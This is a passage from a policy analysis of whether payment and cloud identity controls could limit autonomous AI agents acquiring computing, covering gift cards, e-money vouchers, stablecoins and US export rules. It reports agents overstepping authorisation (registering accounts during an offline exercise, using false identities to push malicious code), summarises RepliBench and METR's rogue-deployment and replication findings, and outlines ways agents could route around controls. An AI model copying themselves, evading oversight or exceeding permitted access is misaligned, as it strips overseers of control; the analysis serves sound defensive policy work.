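Conversion losses are still a smaller problem than low income. sami had one paying client in 79 days and earned about $0.63 a day. To cover costs of $30 a day, it would have needed about 47 times that income with no conversion losses, and about 62 times with both the 80% and 95% rates applied.

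An agent can, however, cut its running cost by switching to a cheaper model or doing nothing for a week. If it could get by on $1 a day, it would need only $1.32 in daily income at the same conversion rates, and sami earned nearly half of that. An agent on that budget might keep running for a long time, but it could do very little, including paid work.

### From six vouchers to 6,700

Europe's €150 exemption, though small for a person, is large enough for a cheap agent. Six €150 instruments would hold €900, about a month of the agent's running costs. Holding €1 million would take 6,667 instruments.

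The next table compares this with the US limit of $2,000 a day on an exempt closed-loop card, assuming that someone loads each card once and, for simplicity, that a euro equals a dollar.

| Amount | What it pays for | US cards at $2,000 | EU instruments at €150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | A small agent for 30 days | 1 | 6 |
| 2,124 | One H100 chip for 30 days | 2 | 15 |
| 16,992 | One H100 server for 30 days | 9 | 114 |
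| 1,000,000 | Just under five H100 servers for a year | 500 | 6,667 |

The table shows only how much value the cards could hold. That value would help an agent only if a computing company accepted the cards, and few retail cards can be used to buy computing. A European issuer monitoring its transactions would also be more likely to notice thousands of linked purchases than six.

The Los Angeles gift card case showed that organised people can handle thousands of cards. Software could track 6,700 codes more easily than those launderers could, but it would still need somebody to supply the codes and a seller willing to accept them.

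A large operation would have good reason to use stablecoins instead, since a private wallet has no €150 limit. However, many stablecoin issuers could freeze the whole balance at once.

### Tests of identity checks and rogue agents

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing identity checks at financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

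The institute tracked progress on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are overall rates, so they do not show how often the models passed an identity check. Models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power. They were worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

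At the time, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. Those results are now more than a year old, and the models it tested are several generations behind.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes several more recent incidents in which agents went beyond what anyone had authorised. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise that its instructions described as offline, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The agent tried to register an account on a software site, which required an email address, and getting the email address required a phone number. It tried and failed to get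 money for a number, then found a free email service and completed the registration.

The lack of money hindered the agent but did not stop it. 80,000 Hours describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that had run out of credits. Claude searched online for a free model and used that instead. Free services will not support a large operation, but they can replace some of the small purchases that a payment control would catch.

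IST also discusses an August report from the UK AI Security Institute about its own cybersecurity tests. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the model companies' misuse filters. An agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent used false identities without being specifically told to, but the case is weak evidence about financial identity checks, because inventing a persona for a discussion page is much easier than giving a bank the documents it requires.

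METR studied a different situation in its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that agents at the four companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it or allowing it, and that they had a motive to do so. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined attempt to shut it down.

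An agent inside an AI company does not have to pay for its computing, because the company already does, so a bank has no payment from the agent to refuse. Billing records can still help expose the agent. 80,000 Hours lists them among the things such an agent would have to worry about, since unexplained use can show up there.

METR found a fairly mundane motive. Developers train agents to finish tasks and often give them limited computing, so an agent may take more to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and companies have since released stronger models.

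### Is payment a real barrier?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) looked at agents outside AI companies and found no decisive barrier to them acquiring the resources they would need to spread.

Other AI safety researchers in the online debate doubted this. They accepted that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. They also argued that a larger operation would be easier to detect. Those who sided with METR replied that a great many AI chips are already in use around the world, that some rental companies check customers very lightly, and that a few countries could undo the efforts of the rest.

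The two sides were closer than this suggests, because even people who thought rogue agents would be hard to eliminate accepted that governments could limit their scale and that they would struggle to compete with companies that have far more chips. Payment controls could therefore do little to stop the first small agent but a lot to keep a large group from growing. The figures above fit that position well, since an agent could easily hold $900 in almost any form, but not $1 million.

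The argument also tended to start from agents that already had money. Such agents have several places to spend it, but few agents have obtained much, and tests since then suggest that getting money is harder than spending it, at least by honest means.

Demand for computing could make it easier or harder for an agent to rent servers. A rental company with waiting customers can turn away a buyer it knows nothing about and rent to someone else. If The Information is right that sellers now have unsold servers, some may become less choosy. This is a guess about their incentives, and the rental figures don't show whether companies have changed their checks.

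An agent that takes computing without paying, as the intruder did with about $600,000 of METR's credits, escapes payment controls altogether.

### A small agent with a human helper

An agent can already keep running with a person's help. The helper can add credits to an account, rent a server or send stablecoins to the agent's wallet, and many people could afford $900 a month. sami and some of Conway's automatons have already depended on such help.

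The agent may never deal with a regulated firm, but the helper almost certainly does. If the helper pays a cloud company by card, the payment looks like any other customer's. Gift cards change little in this arrangement, except that they weaken the link between the helper and the agent.

In most cases the helper is also the person to approach if the agent causes harm. Finding that person is harder if the agent has many supporters. Thirty people who each gave a dollar a day could keep it running, and none of them would have to see themselves as its principal. Any one of them could stop giving without shutting it down. AI Village's agents raised money for charity, so an agent with a following might raise some for itself. The company that supplied its model or server could still stop it.

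### A small agent on its own

In theory, an agent without a helper could complete all four stages using stablecoins. None of the experiments and public ledgers described earlier shows an agent that did so and covered its full costs. Even the businesses in Andon Labs' latest test fell well short of covering their full costs, and they had bank accounts and starting money, which an agent without a helper would lack.

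An agent with no income could still run for a while if somebody gave it enough money. At $30 a day, a year of operation costs $10,950. An agent with that amount in stablecoins and a supplier that accepted them would have a year to find customers, or longer if it cut its spending. A regulated firm would find this agent no easier to stop than one that earned its own income.

The agent's greatest weakness would be its dependence on a few companies. If it bought model use from an AI company, that company could close its account. If it rented a single H100 instead, it would need about $93 a day at the illustrative conversion rates, and the machine's owner could still end the rental. Ordinary faults that a human owner could fix the next morning, such as the login mix-up in Bottleneck Labs' first test, would also threaten it.

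Agents are getting better at both business and software, so this answer is the most likely to change. A modest rise in their income might be enough to change it, especially if computing becomes cheaper.

### A large operation

Gift cards, small vouchers and barter could not realistically support a large operation. Renting 100 H100 servers would cost about $1.7 million a month, which would take more than 11,000 cards or vouchers worth €150 each. At the illustrative conversion rates, the operation would have to bring in about $2.2 million a month to cover that.

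Those rates would probably get worse at that scale. A dealer who pays 80% for one card may pay a lower rate for a thousand, and the two resellers of AI access that Okta described were small businesses. Barter on that scale would probably need an operator, and the authorities could look for that operator.

Stablecoins remove the need for large numbers of cards, so the main barrier for a large operation would be finding companies willing to rent it enough servers. A company that rents out 100 servers has a strong commercial reason to know who will pay next month's bill, and it may ask questions that it would not ask about a $30 purchase. Splitting the operation among many suppliers would create more accounts to maintain and more chances for someone to notice. METR's finding that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation also suggests that a large operation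 would be hard to hide, although the finding concerned AI companies' own systems and models from early 2026.

A criminal group that used agents would not face the same limits, because its members could open accounts, sign contracts and receive goods, as the gift card launderers did. Banks and police would be dealing with a human organisation that used AI, and most of its money could move through ordinary accounts, as most reported scam losses already do.

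## Who can close these channels, and at what cost?

An agent that avoids banks still depends on other companies, such as the issuer of its balance, the shop that sold the card and the owner of the server it runs on. Any of them can refuse to serve it, and lawmakers can require them to, but each knows only part of what the agent is doing.

| Control point | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually doesn't know |
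|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Activations, balance checks and spending | A balance, an account or a type of transfer | Who holds the code and how they got it |
| Retailer | The buyer, the payment and the size of the purchase | A sale | Where the card goes afterwards |
| Lawmaker | What firms and victims report | Any product or practice, but slowly | What happens in private sales and swaps |
| Computing provider | The account, its payment method and how much computing it uses | Access to a server or model, at once | Who is really using the account, and for what |

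### Issuers

Issuers have the most direct control because they keep the ledger. They can cap a balance, make a new card unusable for a day, cancel it or prevent transfers, as Valve did with Counter-Strike keys. They can do all of this without knowing the customer's name.

A delay might have hindered Jun Wang, who often redeemed cards within hours of the victim's purchase. But it helps only if the victim realises what has happened before the delay ends, and it would annoy people buying last-minute gifts. An issuer could instead delay only suspicious cards. The FTC's advisory committee on scams against older adults similarly recommends that card brands and processors learn how customers normally check and redeem balances, then look for unusual patterns before approving a request. It also suggests evaluating the "digital signature" of whoever redeems the card, which presumably means details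 such as the device and connection.

Misuse of a gift card is harder to spot than a stolen bank card because people usually buy gift cards for someone else, so a new holder in another city is normal. The committee also wants companies to share transaction data, which could expose launderers who use one brand's cards to buy another's.

The committee reports no results for these measures. Valve's change is still the clearest evidence for issuer control, but Valve hasn't said how much fraud stopped and how much moved to other items.

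### Retailers

A shop can stop a scam before any money is lost. The advisory committee recommends warning signs, cashier training and technical controls at the till that detect purchases typical of scam victims. A cashier who asks an anxious customer why they need $2,000 in gift cards might prevent the whole loss, but online shops and self-service tills have no cashier to ask.

Maryland went further in 2024 with the first US law against card draining, the theft of balances through tampered cards. The Maryland Attorney General's *Stopping Gift Card Scams* explains that cards must come in sealed packaging that shows tampering and hides all numeric codes on the card. The rules have applied to open-loop cards since June 2025 and to closed-loop cards since October 2025. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes some exceptions for cards with chips. Companies must also keep detailed transaction records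 for at least three years and let police inspect them, which could help investigators connect a payment to a card number. Shops that display open-loop cards must train the employees who regularly sell them.

New Jersey's law requires fraud warnings and sets rules for displaying cards. It took effect in October 2025, but the state delayed enforcement until February 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers physical cards, including those sold online, but not codes sent by email.

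The Maryland law has changed the cards. AARP's *New Maryland Gift Card Law Tackles Fraud* reports that Target announced it would stop printing codes on its cards and have an employee add a label with the code at checkout. But no one has published a measurement of whether losses have fallen. The FTC's annual figures are a poor test because they mostly reflect telephone scams, which sealed packaging doesn't prevent, so the law could end card draining and barely change the FTC's total.

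More recent state laws mostly punish the thieves. *We Need Stronger Criminal Laws To Stop Gift Card Fraud*, from the Retail Industry Leaders Association, a trade group for large retailers, lists 20 states with criminal laws on gift card fraud. Half of the laws took effect in 2026, including a second Maryland law on 1 October. Newsroom America reported on 5 October that Michigan's governor had signed bills against gift card fraud. According to LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4599* (2025), one of the bills before the legislature would add the offence to the state's 2012 law on organised crime.

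These laws address a gap. As ICSC, the shopping centre industry's trade group, points out, thieves can take large quantities of unactivated cards and face little punishment. Prosecutors can already punish the laundering that follows. For example, a federal court sentenced Wang to 70 months in prison in July 2026. It is too early to measure the effect of laws that began in October.

Retailers and police are also trying to share more information. The Michigan Attorney General (2025) became the first partner in the Gift Card Fraud Prevention Alliance. RILA's charitable foundation runs the alliance, which also includes payment processors and technology companies. Such an alliance could connect a sale at one chain with spending at another, which neither chain could do alone.

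### Lower limits and more identity checks

Legislators could lower the amount a card can hold before its issuer has to identify customers. The US limit of $2,000 did not hinder the Los Angeles group, which moved about $2.5 million through 5,000 smaller cards. If a lower limit led issuers to cap cards at $150, moving the same sum would take about 16,700 cards.

Lower limits are a better tool against today's launderers than against AI agents. They would hurt a gang that pays people to carry cards into shops, but would matter much less to software that redeems codes online, because it can process the extra codes at almost no cost.

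Another option is to require identification when someone resells a card to a dealer. This would affect only people who want to exchange a card for cash or another card, not those who give one as a present. It would not cover private sales, such as those in the messaging app where the Los Angeles group got its card numbers, or agents that spend cards instead of reselling them.

Checking identity at redemption would cover far more, because a card is useful only when someone spends it. It would also be the most intrusive option. Someone with a $25 bookshop gift card would have to show identification to buy a novel they could buy anonymously with cash.

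US policy isn't moving towards wider identity checks. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed new customer due diligence rules for banks and other financial institutions. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks, welcomed the proposal as a way to focus on the greatest threats while "reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". An administration with that aim seems unlikely to extend identity checks to retailers such as bookshops.

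### Computing providers

Every agent needs computing power, whatever it pays with. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do. The proposal's aims were to monitor the development of the most powerful AI models and close a gap in export controls.

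Under their scheme, a provider would estimate each customer's total computation from its billing records, which already include the hours that chips are in use. The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's code or data. Before a customer reached a set threshold, the provider would verify the company, its senior staff and its ultimate owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers to the government.

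An unclear source of funding could count as one sign of high risk, and the customer might have to explain it or lose access. This part of the scheme comes closest to addressing the problem of agents paying with untraceable value. A cloud company could refuse a customer with a large, unexplained stablecoin balance even if no bank had handled the money.

But the threshold is far too high to cover most agents. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The large operation in the previous section, with 100 H100 servers at $1.7 million a month, would take more than two years to spend that much. A small agent on $900 a month would never come close. The proposal also does not cover inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer requests, which is mainly what an agent needs to keep running.

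Egan and Heim mention agents in a footnote, where they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself. They say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. That check could work for accounts of any size, but they don't explain how it would apply to small ones.

Customers could also split a project among several accounts or providers, as people split bank transactions after US banks had to report those above $10,000. Cloud companies could share records to catch this, but Egan and Heim warn that competition law may restrict such sharing.

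The banking precedent also shows how much depends on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers. Nobody has tested such a scheme on cloud companies at scale, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work.

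### The unfinished cloud identification rule

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader duty. Providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources such as servers and storage, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American services.

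The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have reached much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, because its identity check applied whether or not the customer was training a frontier model. It defined a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider for an account. An agent without a principal fits neither description easily, so a provider following the rule would have had to find the person or company behind it. An agent using an American's account would have passed as an American customer. The rule also might not have covered someone who bought access to a language model without renting a server.

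Nearly three years later, no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the instruction to verify foreign customers came from the other, issued in January 2021. The government could still return to the idea.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 a new US export rule took effect for data centres that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. The Commerce Department's export control agency (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. Before that, the agency had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

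The rule mainly requires suppliers to get licences, rather than imposing a general duty to identify customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers.

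In practice, a data centre operator can't tell where a customer's parent company is without asking. The rule therefore gives large operators a reason to investigate their customers, though not so much those renting a single chip. Morrison Foerster advises these operators to review their due diligence. An agent without a company behind it has no headquarters, and the rule's definitions don't seem to account for such a customer.

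An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, does explicitly require customer identification. One of its conditions for certain chip exports to China is that the final recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. This duty falls on the recipients of those licensed chips, not on cloud companies in general.

### What tighter limits would cost

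A coalition of European retail, payment and gift card associations estimated in *Joint Recommendations for the Trilogue Negotiations on AMLR* that 50 to 70 million people in Europe used exempt e-money products in 2022. The coalition described these products as the last regulated way to pay without giving a name. An identity check would be awkward because one person typically buys the card and another spends it. Like Frantz, the coalition expected fewer of these products to be available if issuers had to identify everyone.

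The coalition's members sell these products, but millions of people do make small purchases this way, and most have done nothing to justify a record of their identity. The coalition also points out that the payments remain traceable. That weakens the claim that the cards offer strong privacy, but it also gives police something to investigate without every customer being identified in advance.

People without bank accounts would lose a way to pay online as well as some privacy, because they can't use cash for most online purchases. More than 800,000 shops in the EU sell e-money products, according to EuroCommerce's *Trilogue Recommendations on PSD3/PSR* (2025). If buying a voucher required the same documents as opening a bank account, people who couldn't open an account might not be able to buy a voucher either.

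Small shops face costs even under the milder state laws. The law firm Hinshaw notes that these laws vary by state and do not exempt merchants that sell only a few cards or only their own. Bank-style checks would cost much more. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

If identity checks on gift cards cost 1% of that, or $407 million a year, they would cost more than the $233 million in gift card losses that victims reported to the FTC in 2025. If true losses were nearer the $3.2 billion in the earlier illustration, the checks would cover their cost by preventing about one dollar in eight of those losses. The 1% is only an assumption, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the true losses, which nobody has measured well.

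Closing these channels would also push some of the crime elsewhere, as the RUSI researchers suggested about games. A scam caller who can no longer use gift cards may ask for a bank transfer instead, and take more money. Agents would probably turn to stablecoins, whose public trail could make the agents easier to trace, even if it didn't stop them.

### Can issuers be left to do this themselves?

The practical case for relying on issuers is that they can cancel a balance without waiting for a court, change a product quickly and avoid collecting everyone's documents. EuroCommerce argues that in Europe the licensed issuer is already legally responsible for the shops that distribute its e-money. Issuers also have reputations to protect, and Valve gave up fees when it restricted its keys.

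However, issuers and retailers are paid when a customer buys a card, and a customer who was tricked into buying one bears the loss. Maryland's experience supports this criticism. ProPublica's *The nation’s first law protecting against gift card draining has passed* (2024) describes industry pushback against the state's packaging law. Dieter, writing for AARP, reports that industry representatives resisted at first, then agreed to compromises and said they would probably change packaging in every market. The Retail Gift Card Association told AARP that companies were already working on improvements, but that the law "did help us drive faster change".

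The industry has supported criminal penalties more than packaging laws, which put the work on the industry instead of on police and prosecutors. RILA campaigns for criminal penalties, and ICSC reports that retailers and card manufacturers have backed bills for them in Massachusetts.

Issuers seem to act most readily when they bear the loss. Reversed card payments probably explain some of Valve's concern about keys. AI companies pay for the computing when someone abuses free credits, so they have a reason to check new accounts. When a scam victim buys a gift card with their own money, the payment is often not reversed, and the issuer keeps the money. Lawmakers could change that by making issuers refund some victims. This would give companies a reason to delay suspicious redemptions without requiring them to identify every customer, though they might also refuse more honest customers or raise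 their prices.

### Which measures would affect agents?

Sealed packaging, warning signs and cashier training would have almost no effect on agents, which buy codes online. Purchase limits would affect them more if sellers could tell which wallets belonged to the same customer. Checks on the device redeeming a card might detect automated use, but they would also flag an agent buying groceries for its owner, so card brands would need a way for legitimate agents to show whom they act for.

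Spending alerts and caps on API keys would be cheap and useful against an agent that uses someone else's account. An identity check wouldn't help in that case, because the provider would already have the real owner's details. METR had no alert or cap to warn it of the theft. Providers could offer caps on every key and send alerts to all customers, including those with free credits.

The strongest measure against an agent with its own account would be for computing providers to require an identifiable person or company behind every account. A person who helps an agent could still pass that check, but the provider would know whom to contact if the agent caused harm. The rule would have to cover providers in many countries, or agents could rent elsewhere. It would also make a student who rents one chip for a weekend hand over identity documents. A lighter check for small accounts, such as a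 verified payment method, may be a better compromise. The agent's payments for computing would then go through a regulated firm again.
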